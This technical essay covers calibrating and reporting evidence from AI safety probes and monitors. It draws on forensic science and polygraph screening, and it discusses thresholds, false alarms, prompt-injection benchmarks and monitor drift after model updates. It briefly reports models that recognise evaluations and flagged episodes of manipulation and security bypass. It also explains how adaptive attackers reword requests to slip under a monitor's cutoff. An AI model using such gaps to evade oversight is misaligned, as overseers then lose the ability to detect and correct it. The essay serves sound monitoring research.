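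The Justice Department rejected PCAST's advice on which evidence courts should admit. It argued that black-box studies are not the only way to establish validity, and that a study's average error rate may not apply to a particular examiner or comparison. The second argument is partly right, because an easy comparison deserves more trust than a hard one. But it supports more detailed testing, and does not justify an expert implying that the error rate is zero. *How trial judges should think about forensic science evidence* warns judges that disinterested scientists and testifying examiners often have very different views of how well forensic claims have stood up to testing.

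In a comment, Morrison and many co-authors criticized PCAST for keeping a framework that sorts results into "match" and "non-match", which they said discards information. They argued that experts should calculate LRs directly. The same objection applies to a probe report that gives only flags.

Since 2018 the Justice Department has issued standard language for testimony by its forensic examiners in each field. They may not claim that a method has a zero error rate, cite the number of examinations they have done as a measure of accuracy, or say that they have excluded every other possible source. Fingerprint examiners may still say that two prints came from the same source. The federal rules of evidence were amended in 2023 to make clearer that an expert's opinion must not go beyond what the method can reliably support.

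### How to count an "inconclusive"

An error rate also depends on how researchers count inconclusive answers. The one firearms study that satisfied PCAST included 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 22, correctly ruled one out in 1,421 and answered "inconclusive" in 735.

| Treatment of the inconclusive answers | Calculation | False-positive or error rate |
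|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Left out | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Counted as errors | 757 / 2,178 | 35% |

PCAST left inconclusive answers out of its error rates. The psychologists Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argue that an inconclusive answer can be an error if the evidence was good enough to support a verdict. Otherwise, an examiner could achieve a perfect record by declining every hard comparison. Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler reply that "inconclusive" makes no claim about the source, so it can't be false. It is also the right answer when the marks are too poor to support any other.

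Both sides have a point, but the dispute matters less if researchers publish the counts of each answer for each kind of pair. Readers can then calculate an LR for every answer, as Lund and Iyer did for "inconclusive".

Probes that send uncertain cases to another model raise the same problem. Suppose the probe in the worked example clears requests that score below 1, flags those above 2.33 and sends the rest to another model. It flags 37% of H1 cases and sends on 47%. A developer who leaves out the cases sent on can report a detection rate of 70% instead of 37%, while the false-positive rate rises only from 1.0% to 1.2%.

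### A checklist for probe reports

The sentences below apply these lessons to the probe in the worked example and to a deception probe that performs equally well. The range of LRs in the fifth row is invented.

| Faulty sentence | Corrected sentence |
|---|---|
| The probe detected deception. | The reply scored 3 on the deception probe. This score is about 55 times more probable if the reply contradicts what the model's tools reported than if it does not. |
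| We are 98% confident that this is misuse. | At our measured base rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability of misuse is about 5%. |
| The probe was never wrong in our tests. | None of 300 innocent test requests triggered an alarm, so the false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%. |
| Two monitors agree. | Both probes scored 3. Their scores are correlated, so the combined LR is 85. |
| The LR is 55. | The LR is 55 with our current settings and between 20 and 90 with the other settings we tried. |
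| The false-positive rate is 1%. | Of the innocent test requests, the probe flagged 1%, passed 15% to another model and cleared 84%. |

The claim "the probe detected deception" is like the hair examiners' claim to have found one person's hair, because both present a similarity as an established fact. A reviewer should ask what else could produce the same score, such as fiction, an honest mistake or an instruction to play a role.

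"98% confident" is an invented statistical weight unless the writer can say where the number came from. If it is the probe's sigmoid output, the writer is assuming that the cases being scored have the same mix of positives and negatives as the training data. If it is 1 minus a false-positive rate of 2%, the writer has transposed the conditional, as a juror might have done with Meadow's figure. If it is the writer's own feeling, the report should leave it out.

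A report that says a probe was "never wrong in our tests" is citing past casework as proof. The probe in the worked example has a false-positive rate of 1% at a threshold of 2.33, yet about one in 20 tests of 300 innocent requests would produce no false alarms. The same probe would raise about 10,000 false alarms in a million live requests. A reviewer should ask how many innocent cases were in the test, how hard they were and whether anyone used them to choose the threshold.

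Reporting that "two monitors agree" repeats the mistake in the Mayfield case if the monitors rely on the same evidence or if one is given the other's verdict. Agreement can still be useful, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) improved performance by combining probes with separate classifiers. But when a second classifier examines only what the first has flagged, the report should give the second classifier's error rate on innocent exchanges that the first flagged, rather than its error rate on ordinary traffic.

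### Safety reports from 2026

AI developers now describe evidence from their models' internals in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. A card may run to hundreds of pages, and most readers will see only a few summary sentences, so those sentences should pass the checks too.

The summary in Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 says that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". The sentence names the two groups being compared, and "appear" is a reasonable hedge. But it gives no error rate, and "largely able" could describe an AUROC of 0.8 or 0.99. It also doesn't mention that test conversations may differ from real ones in length, topic or style, which a probe could use to separate them even if the model did not represent the conversation as a test. A better sentence would give the AUROC on conversations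 matched for length and topic, next to the result for a classifier that only counts words. The summary does report separately that awareness of being evaluated has had only modest effects on behaviour so far, which is good practice because it keeps claims about activations apart from claims about behaviour.

For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic inhibited the internal representations of evaluation awareness and tested the model's behaviour, including for deception. This tests whether the representations affect what the model does, which a probe score alone can't show.

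Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview covers large-scale monitoring of activations during training. According to the third-party summary *White-Box Interpretability*, an automated system flagged transcripts in which a feature (a pattern of activations researchers have labelled with a concept) was in the top 1% of its range. The flagged transcripts included episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security. This is a sensible way to choose transcripts to read, but a top-1% rule flags something even when nothing is wrong, so the number of flags is not evidence of how common misconduct is. To estimate an error rate, researchers would also need to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

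In one flagged example, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. Saying "the model felt guilty" would be the same kind of overstatement as "the probe detected deception". According to the summary, a simpler explanation is that the feature responds to words such as "dishonest". The summary also notes that one of the card's techniques may confabulate, but that researchers treat a concept as well supported if it comes up consistently at several positions in the text. Neighbouring positions share most of their context, so consistency across them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses.

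OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI does not attribute the flags to activation probes, but the same checks apply. OpenAI states the comparison clearly and gives the number of tasks, but it provides no error rate for the monitor and no alternative explanation for the drop.

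The drop is hard to interpret without the monitor's error rates. Suppose Sol received 60 flags and Astra 30. If 20 of each model's flags were false and the monitor missed nothing, real misconduct fell from 40 cases to 10, a larger proportional drop than the halving in flags. But if every flag was correct and the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misconduct and only 40% of Astra's, each model misbehaved 75 times. Reading a random sample of unflagged tasks from each model would help distinguish these possibilities, although the sample would need to be large if misconduct is rare.

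OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good example of how to qualify a claim like "never wrong in our tests". Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to also consider the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. It also clarified which tests it had built after training, which helps readers judge how independent the results are.

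## Letting an automated policy act on the score

Most requests that a probe scores never reach a human reviewer. A program compares the score with a threshold and lets the request through, records it or stops it. Someone has to set that threshold in advance, which is fairly easy with a calibrated likelihood ratio (LR) if they can say how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

### A threshold from costs

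An automated policy can make two kinds of mistake. It can act on an H2 case (a false alarm) or fail to act on an H1 case (a miss). Call their costs C_fa and C_miss. If the probability of H1 is p, acting costs (1 − p) × C_fa on average, and doing nothing costs p × C_miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when the posterior odds, p/(1 − p), exceed C_fa/C_miss. Since the posterior odds are the prior odds times the LR, the policy should act when

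LR > (C_fa / C_miss) / prior odds

*Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* (2024) derives this rule for forensic evidence, and *The BOSARIS Toolkit* gives its logarithmic form for speaker recognition. Applying the rule requires an estimate of how many times worse one mistake is than the other, but not of the absolute harm of either.

In the worked example, suppose the action is to send a request to a reviewer, and missing an attack request is 200 times as bad as wasting a review. The prior odds are 1/999, so the cutoff is an LR of 999/200, or about 5, which corresponds to a score of 1.8. About 3.6% of H2 cases and 58% of H1 cases score higher. Any other threshold costs more:

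| Threshold | LR at threshold | False alarms per million requests | Attack requests missed, out of 1,000 | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 158,500 | 159 | 190,000 |
| 1.8 | 5 | 35,500 | 423 | 120,000 |
| 2.33 | 14 | 9,900 | 629 | 136,000 |
| 3.0 | 55 | 1,350 | 841 | 170,000 |
| No alarms at all | – | 0 | 1,000 | 200,000 |

At the best threshold, about 1 alarm in 63 is real. The threshold allows this many false alarms because, given the costs, review breaks even when 1 in 200 of the requests reviewed is an attack.

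If the LRs are calibrated, a policy that follows this rule does at least as well on average as one that never acts. *Reconciling common source* proves this from the fact that LRs of k or more are at least k times as common among H1 cases as among H2 cases. Here 58% of H1 cases exceed the cutoff of 5, so at most 58/5, or about 12%, of H2 cases can exceed it. Even that many false alarms would do only as much harm as the detections prevent.

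The proviso, as stated in *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier* (2021), is that the prior must equal the real frequency of H1 and the LRs must match the real score distributions. Suppose a developer skips the conversion and treats the probe's sigmoid output as the probability of misuse. With these costs, the policy should act on any probability above 1 in 201. If the probe was trained on equal numbers of misuse and innocent requests, its output crosses that threshold at a score of −1.65, so the policy would send 95% of innocent requests to reviewers.

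### Screening everyone or examining one incident

The cutoff depends on the prior odds as much as on the costs, so a threshold that suits one job can be badly wrong for another. With the same costs, an incident team that already puts the probability of H1 at 1 in 10 gets a cutoff of 9/200, or 0.045. It should review any request that scores above −0.55, which includes 71% of innocent requests.

The US government ran into this problem with lie detectors. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical test with an AUROC of 0.90 used on two groups of 10,000 people. The first group is criminal suspects, half of them guilty, and the second is employees at national laboratories, ten of whom are spies.

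| Share of guilty people the threshold catches | Suspects who fail | Of these, guilty | Employees who fail | Of these, spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4,800 | 4,000 (83%) | 1,606 | 8 (0.5%) |
| 50% | 2,670 | 2,500 (94%) | 345 | 5 (1.4%) |
| 20% | 1,019 | 1,000 (98%) | 41 | 2 (5%) |

In the top row, failing the test has an LR of 5 for both groups. A suspect who fails is very probably guilty, but an employee who fails is almost certainly innocent. A stricter threshold clears most of the innocent employees who would otherwise fail, but eight of the ten spies then pass too. The test would still classify about 99.5% of employees correctly, so this kind of accuracy figure means little when H1 is rare.

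The National Research Council doubted that real polygraphs reach an AUROC of 0.90. Probes sometimes do, but the arithmetic is the same for any test with that accuracy. The council concluded that if agencies screen employees at all, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation and not be the basis for a personnel decision. It was just as worried about people who pass. Officials at several agencies believed that a pass cleared someone of suspicion, but with a strict threshold most spies would pass too.

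The council noted that doctors sometimes screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests, but usually have a more accurate follow-up test for anyone who tests positive. Polygraph examiners had no such follow-up test. Probes have one advantage over polygraphs here, because an operator can have a stronger classifier or a person read the flagged conversation, which at least settles what the user asked for.

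### Alarm budgets are not evidence

The National Research Council declined to calculate a best threshold for polygraph screening. It argued that there was no scientific basis for putting damaged morale and a missed spy on one numerical scale, and that reasonable people would disagree about their relative importance. The same argument could apply to the figure of 200 in the worked example.

Every threshold implies a cost ratio, even if nobody chose it, so I think this objection is a reason to publish the ratio rather than avoid one.

 

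Suppose an operator has enough staff to review 1% of innocent traffic, so it sets the threshold at 2.33. The LR there is 14, which makes this the best cutoff only if a miss is about 70 times as bad as a false alarm. If the operator believes the true ratio is 200, it has an argument for hiring reviewers, because lowering the threshold to 1.8 would catch another 206 attack requests per million, with about 124 more reviews for each.

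An alarm budget is a good reason to move a threshold, but it doesn't change the evidence about any particular request. If half the reviewers go on leave, the operator may raise the threshold from 2.33 to 2.58 to halve the false alarms, but a request that scores 3 still has an LR of 55. *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting* makes the same distinction in a criminal trial, where the posterior probability expresses the doubt about guilt, and the relative harms of false acquittal and false conviction determine how much doubt is reasonable.

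A log should therefore store the LR and the threshold separately. An operator who reports the distance above the threshold as the strength of evidence will understate it, as when an LR of 55 became 3.8 in the earlier example. Calling every alarm "strong evidence" can overstate it, because with a threshold of 1.8, a request can trigger an alarm with an LR of 5, which is "weak support" on the ENFSI scale.

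### The alarm unit

So far, each alarm has covered one request. But an AI agent may call its model dozens of times during a task, and an alarm on any one of those calls is enough to send the whole task to a reviewer. The alarm unit is whatever one alarm sends to review, such as a request, a task or a whole trajectory (the full record of an agent's run).

False alarms build up quickly within a unit. If each of n opportunities has a false-positive rate of p, and they are independent, then

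false-positive rate per unit = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each request has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one alarm is 23% for a task with five requests, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. Requests within a task usually resemble each other, so these figures are only a rough guide. For ten requests, Gao shows that the rate per task could be anywhere from 5%, if the same tasks set off every alarm, to 50%, if no task sets off more than one. The developer can't tell from data on single requests where in that range the rate lies, and so has to measure whole tasks.

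Keeping the false-positive rate at 5% per task makes individual attack requests harder to catch. If a task has ten independent requests, each can have a false-positive rate of at most 0.5%. In the worked example, that raises the threshold from 1.64 to 2.57 and lowers the chance of catching a single attack request from 64% to 29%.

The LR also depends on whether the unit is a request or a task. Suppose a malicious task contains one attack request and nine innocent ones. If the highest score in a task is 3, the LR for the task is only about 6, because any of the ten requests in an innocent task could reach that score. If 1 request in 1,000 is an attack and each attack belongs to a different task, 1 task in 100 is malicious, and the probability that this task is malicious is about 6%. An operator who mistakenly combined the request's LR of 55 with the task's base rate would get 36%.

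### How many innocent cases a threshold needs

The false-positive rate at a threshold is estimated from H2 cases, and the estimate may be poor when there are few of them. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that at most 5% of innocent units will raise an alarm, without assuming a shape for the score distribution. The safest threshold available from the data is the highest score among m innocent units.

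That threshold is too low only if all m units happened to score below the true 5% point, which is the score that exactly 5% of innocent units exceed. Each unit has a 95% chance of scoring below it, so for independent units the chance that all of them do is 0.95ᵐ. This falls below 5% when m reaches 59. In general, for a budget α and an accepted risk of error δ,

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| False-alarm budget | Innocent units needed for 95% confidence |
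|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are minimums, and a developer who only just meets them will catch fewer H1 cases than one with more data. In the worked example, a threshold that exactly 1% of H2 cases exceed would catch 37% of H1 cases. A threshold set at the highest of 299 H2 scores, typically about 2.8, catches only 20%. With 2,000 H2 cases, the developer can set the threshold at the 13th-highest score with the same confidence and catch about 31%.

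The units must be independent and come from the same population as the live traffic. Ten attempts at one task count as one unit.

### Four probes that failed as alarms

Gao used this method to test whether probes with good AUROCs could support an alarm policy. The study covers four settings, and for each one Gao fixed eight things that a claim about a monitor depends on. Here they are for AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in the text that an agent's tools return:

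| Field | What it specifies | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The event the score predicts | The agent carries out the planted instruction |
| Observability | What a monitor without activations could see | Everything up to and including the planted text |
| Identity | Which cases count as the same and must stay together when splitting the data | Cases that share a user task |
| Timing | When the probe takes its score | At the agent's next step, before it acts |
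| Unit | What one alarm costs one review | One security case, attempted ten times |
| Comparator | What the probe has to beat | A text classifier with forecasts from a larger model |
| Calibration | The cases and rule that set the threshold | The highest safe-attempt score in each of 100 separate cases |
| Cost | The price of monitoring, reviews and mistakes | Only false alarms and detections; no review or blocking costs |

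The other settings were the high-stakes conversations of McKenzie and colleagues, a test of whether a small Llama model is about to refuse a request, and a browser agent working in customer-management software. Gao set each threshold on separate calibration cases, for budgets of 5% and 10%, and then ran the test once. The monitor combines activations with text in the first two rows below and uses activations alone in the rest.

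| Setting | H2 units for calibration | AUROC | 5% budget: false alarms, detected | 10% budget: false alarms, detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| AgentDojo, final token | 100 | 0.803 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| AgentDojo, average over tokens | 100 | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0%, 0% | 0%, 11% |
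| Browser agent | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

None of the monitors met Gao's requirement of 80% detection at both budgets, though for different reasons. On the high-stakes conversations, the false-alarm rate was far below the budget. With only 69 H2 cases, the 5% threshold had to be the highest H2 score, so a larger calibration set might well have allowed a lower threshold and better detection. The refusal monitor had plenty of cases, but at the 5% budget it was limited mainly by overlap between the two groups' scores.

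The averaged AgentDojo probe has the most striking result. Its AUROC was 0.92, but it detected none of the 38 positive cases. The AUROC compares single attempts, while the detection threshold has to exceed the highest safe score over ten attempts in nearly every case. A few high-scoring safe attempts can therefore raise the threshold above every positive case's score while barely changing the AUROC.

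At the 10% budget, the final-token probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and two other monitors reached 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probe would have had only about a 0.2% chance of raising 14 or more false alarms. The test tasks evidently differed from the calibration tasks, even though both came from one benchmark.

The browser agent had only 23 H2 cases, too few for either budget, since even the 10% budget requires 29. Gao's procedure therefore abstains, setting no threshold and raising no alarms. Gao rightly does not count the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success.

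An average false-positive rate can also hide who is most affected by false alarms. At the 5% budget, the text-only AgentDojo monitor had a rate of 2.7% overall but 14% on tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, where both of its false alarms occurred.

In the study, adding activations to the text monitor did raise detection at the 5% budget from 38% to 64% on the high-stakes conversations and from 61% to 72% on refusals, but there was no such gain on AgentDojo. Gao also points out that activations are computed from the text, so they can make information easier to extract but can't add any that the full text lacks.

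Gao acknowledges several limits. The high-stakes and refusal analyses were retrospective, and 207 of the 969 refusal test requests had also appeared in the training data, although results on the remaining 762 were similar. Both agent tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. AgentDojo covered one type of attack and had 38 positive cases, but the plan required 40. The 80% requirement was the project's own choice, and nobody tested the monitors against adaptive attacks.

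The ten-attempt unit calls for particular caution because most agents don't try each task ten times. In a follow-up analysis with one attempt per case, the text-only monitor detected 36% of the 14 positive cases at the 5% budget, up from 5%. At the 10% budget, its detection rate ranged from 5% to 94% depending on which of the ten attempts Gao used. Because the samples are so small, the study is stronger evidence that the details of an alarm policy matter than that any particular probe is useless.

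### Right on average or probably right this time

A popular alternative, conformal risk control, would have given the browser agent a threshold. It bounds the false-alarm rate on average over all the calibration sets that a developer might have drawn. If k of n H2 calibration cases exceed the threshold, the method requires

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

For a 5% budget, 19 cases are enough to keep the average rate across calibration sets within budget, if none exceeds the threshold. But the developer has only one calibration set, and the average is a poor guide to the rate that set will produce. With 19 cases and the threshold at the highest score, the chance that the true rate exceeds 5% is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. With the browser agent's 23 cases, the chance would have been 31%.

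Gao's method limits that chance to 5%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that a guarantee that holds for nearly every calibration set requires a stricter threshold, and usually more data, than one that holds on average. The average guarantee may suit an operator who recalibrates every week, since good and bad weeks will tend to balance out. For a threshold that will stay in place for months, the stronger guarantee seems worth the extra data.

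Learn-then-Test extends the stronger guarantee to several error rates at once, so a developer can require both few false alarms and few misses. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) explains that the method starts from the hypothesis that a candidate threshold's error rate is above the target. It keeps the threshold only if a test on the calibration data rejects that hypothesis, with a correction for testing many candidates. If no threshold passes, the method abstains.

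Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this on robots in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*. Their probe reads the activations of a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, and it raises an alarm when it predicts that the robot is about to fail. They counted a detection only if the alarm came no later than the failure, which is sensible for any policy meant to prevent failures.

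One comparison of calibration methods covered 14 runs, with false-alarm targets between 10% and 50%. Learn-then-Test set no threshold in 4 to 7 of the runs, depending on the target. When it did set one, both error rates always met their targets on familiar tasks. One conformal method always set a threshold but met the false-alarm target in only 57–71% of runs. On unfamiliar tasks, the thresholds Learn-then-Test set met the false-alarm target in 40–86% of cases, and the conformal method's thresholds met it in at most 21%.

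The comparison somewhat favours Learn-then-Test because its figures exclude the runs in which it abstained, which were presumably the hardest. An average guarantee also permits misses in individual runs. Even so, a developer is better off learning before launch that a probe can't support the required rates. None of these guarantees applies when new cases differ from the calibration cases, as the results on unfamiliar tasks illustrate.

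With bounds on both rates, the developer can use the earlier formula to calculate a minimum for precision, the share of alarms that are correct. For the robots, which failed often, this minimum was 58–71%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it would be only about 6% for a monitor certified to detect at least 60% of attacks and flag at most 1% of harmless cases.

### Matching the action to the evidence

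A monitoring system can usually respond in several ways, and each response needs a different threshold. The threshold for each step up in severity depends on the extra harm the stronger action prevents if H1 is true, divided by the extra harm it does if H2 is true. The ratios below are invented, and the rest follows from the worked example.

| Action | Harm prevented ÷ harm done | Minimum LR | Minimum score | Attack requests affected, out of 1,000 | Innocent requests affected, per million |
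|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 841 | 158,500 |
| Queue for review | 200 | 5 | 1.8 | 577 | 35,500 |
| Pause the task | 10 | 100 | 3.3 | 96 | 480 |
| Block | 1 | 1,000 | 4.45 | 7 | 4 |

The probe is useful for the two mild actions but nearly useless for blocking. The minimum LR for blocking is also about the highest that 1,000 H2 reference cases can support under the capping rule. If a wrongful block were twice as bad as a missed attack, the minimum would be 2,000, and no score based on those cases could justify a block.

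Ordering a review queue requires less of a probe than any other use. If reviewers take the highest-scoring cases first and continue until their time runs out, the probe only has to rank the cases. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this with a probe for wrong answers to financial questions. Reviewing the 20% of answers that the probe rated most doubtful caught 45% of the errors, compared with 20% for a random selection. About 30% of all answers were wrong, so roughly two thirds of the reviewed answers would be wrong. The probe's accuracy fell when Wang applied it to a different set of financial questions, so even a ranking needs to be tested on the cases it will be used on.

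Blocking makes more sense for requests that hardly any innocent user would make. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes automatic blocks on activities such as developing ransomware, which the company considers almost always malicious. Organisations that do security work can apply to a verification programme for adjusted access, but the self-service form doesn't cover these activities. Verification is a sensible way to handle hard innocent cases, because a score of 3 has an LR of only 1.2 if the realistic alternative is defensive work. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* says the company enforces its policies with both automated systems and human review.

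### A second classifier for uncertain cases

A stronger classifier can supply the evidence the probe lacks. Suppose an operator adds a language model that flags 90% of attack requests and 2% of innocent ones, and that its mistakes are independent of the probe's. A flag from the model then has an LR of 45, and a pass about 0.1.

Pausing a task requires a combined LR of 100. A flag from the model can't raise the total to 100 if the probe's LR is below 2.2 (100/45), and a pass can't bring it below 100 if the probe's LR is above 980. The model's verdict can change the decision only when the probe's LR is between these values, which correspond to scores of 1.4 and 4.4, so about 8% of innocent traffic needs the second check. Adding this check raises the share of attack requests paused from 10% to 65%, and the number of innocent requests paused from 480 to about 1,600 per million. Wording that misleads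 the probe will often mislead the model too, so the real gain would be smaller.

The two-cutoff system that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini follows the same pattern. They tried many pairs of cutoffs on validation data and recorded the cost and error rate of each.

The probe's single threshold was chosen to minimise a weighted error. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on innocent security questions 2. The validation data contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the quantity minimised was in effect the miss rate plus ten times the false-alarm rate. For calibrated scores, that amounts to a likelihood-ratio cutoff of 10. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that cutoff would be right if a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

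Here are the error rates of the probe they selected for further tests and of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much more expensive classifier:

| Test prompts | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long innocent prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Innocent security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Innocent security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | |
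| Short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that another model disguised as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Weighted error** | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The probe is about 130 times as likely to flag a short attack as it is to flag an ordinary prompt, but only 14 times as likely as it is to flag an innocent security question. People who ask security questions will therefore get a disproportionate share of the false alarms. Kramár and colleagues consider occasional mistakes of this kind acceptable. That may be reasonable if a flag leads to a second check, but less so if it leads to a block.

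The probe and Flash have different weaknesses, which helps explain why combining them worked. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, and a combination outperformed Flash at about one fiftieth of the cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse. The error bars are wide and overlap for most combinations, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

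The study covers only what users type, so it can't show whether a system should interrupt a response. Kramár and colleagues also report that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Such an attacker can keep rewording a request until its score falls below the lower cutoff, so the second classifier never checks it. An operator can limit this by sending a small random sample of low-scoring requests to the second classifier.

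## Keeping the calibration valid after deployment

A likelihood ratio (LR) that was correct at launch can become wrong even if nobody changes the probe. The traffic changes, the company updates the model, and people learn what sets off an alarm. Some of these changes affect only the probability of H1, and the operator can correct for them with one multiplication. Others change the LR itself, so the operator needs suitable labelled cases to find the new value.

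### Four kinds of change

Here is what three of the changes do to a score of 3 in the worked example:

| What changes | LR | Probability of H1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 | 5% |
| Attack requests become ten times as common | 55 | 36% |
| Hard innocent requests become ten times as common | 6 | 0.6% |
| A new model version adds 1 to every score | 7.4 | 0.7% |

A new base rate doesn't change the LR, so the operator only has to update the prior odds in the reports and adjust the thresholds. With the costs used earlier, the threshold for review would drop from 1.8 to about 0.65.

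A change in the mix of innocent cases is harder to deal with. Suppose the company launches a product for security teams, and requests about defence, teaching and fiction grow from 2% of traffic to 20%. About 2% of these requests score about 3, so the number of innocent requests with that score rises from 444 per million to about 4,040, while the number of attack requests with that score stays at 24. A report that still gives an LR of 55 overstates the evidence ninefold.

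Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how large this effect can be in *Beyond AUROC*. They set thresholds for several detectors of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) so that 5% of curated innocent prompts would raise an alarm. On two collections of prompts from real users, the linear probe's false-positive rate ranged from 12% to 26%, depending on the model and the collection. Each threshold was based on only 200 prompts, but chance alone would seldom push the rate above 9%. For Llama-2, the probe caught 95% of attacks on average, so a developer who assumed a 5% false-positive rate would give a flag an LR of 19. On one of the collections, the measured rate was 20%, which gives an LR of about 5. *CyberCane* (2026) reports a similar problem in email filtering, where phishing detectors can exceed their target false-positive rates by 10 to 100 times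 on an organisation's own mail.

A new version of the monitored model can shift the scores even if the traffic stays the same, because the probe learned its weights from the old model's activations. If every score rises by 1, the AUROC is still 0.92, but a score of 3 now means what a score of 2 used to mean. The old threshold of 2.33 would flag 9% of innocent requests instead of 1%.

If attackers or the model adapt to the probe, H1 cases can start to score like H2 cases. This pushes the LR towards 1 and may not show up in the alarms.

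### Updating the model under the probe

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested what happens when a company updates a model and keeps the old probe. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then ran the same probes on newer versions of the models. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, so a developer who checked only the AUROC would have missed these changes.

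The largest change came when Mistral-7B went from its base version to its instruction-tuned version. False positives rose from 1.0% to 15.1% and detections from 40% to 79%, which lowered the LR of a flag from 39 to about 5. After a different Mistral update, detections fell from 74% to 37% and false positives fell much further, so each flag became roughly nine times stronger as evidence, but the probe missed most of the harmful prompts.

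Companies are more likely to update from one chat-trained version to another. Nine comparisons, most of them of this kind, included only three of the eleven large changes. However, Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in those tests, so they don't attribute the difference to the type of update.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning often made probes stale, while quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, mostly didn't. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern. On one small model, standard probes lost 8 to 10 points of AUROC after fine-tuning on refusals.

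Duan recommends mapping the new model's activations back onto the old model's, which requires no labels. This repaired every stale probe that needed it, but Duan judged success by AUROC, which measures only ranking. Shire and Kim tested two such maps. Both preserved the ranking, but the false-positive rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests of one map and 13 of 27 tests of the other. These maps may be good enough for ordering a review queue, but not for stating an LR.

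A simpler repair is to keep the text of the reference cases and run it through the new model. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored innocent prompts and reset the threshold, which brought the average false-positive rate to within 2% of its target. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) describes a similar method for security detectors, in which the scale is refitted on benign traffic at every release so that a given calibrated score always corresponds to the same false-positive rate.

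To report a likelihood ratio, the developer has to re-run the H1 cases too and refit the conversion. If H1 is about what the user asked, the old labels still apply because the requests haven't changed. A deception probe takes more work, since the new model will write new replies and someone has to label them.

### Moving a probe to a new kind of data

Re-running stored cases doesn't help if they no longer resemble live traffic. The operator will have plenty of unlabelled live scores and may be tempted to recalibrate from those alone.

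Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, show why this can fail. Their probes read the activations of models that answer questions about videos, and estimate whether the footage so far contains the evidence needed for an answer. On three evaluations within the domain, the expected calibration error was between 0.10 and 0.14, which they already consider too high for a deployed trigger. They then applied a probe unchanged to an external benchmark:

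| Measure on the external benchmark | Result |
|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 |
| AUROC of a probe trained on that benchmark | 0.83 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.81 |
| Accuracy at the old threshold | 0.14 |
| Accuracy at the best threshold for the new data | 0.87 |

The probe still ranked the video segments fairly well, but it classified 99% of them as ready for an answer when only 13% were. Part of the problem was the base rate, since 69% of the training segments were ready. But the scores themselves must also have shifted, because 79% of the new segments scored above 0.9, and correcting a score of 0.9 for the new base rate only lowers it to about 38%.

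Refitting the threshold on eight labelled videos raised the accuracy to 0.865, slightly below the 0.869 that always answering "not ready" would have scored. With the new threshold, the probe no longer did harm, but its useful information was still in the ranking.

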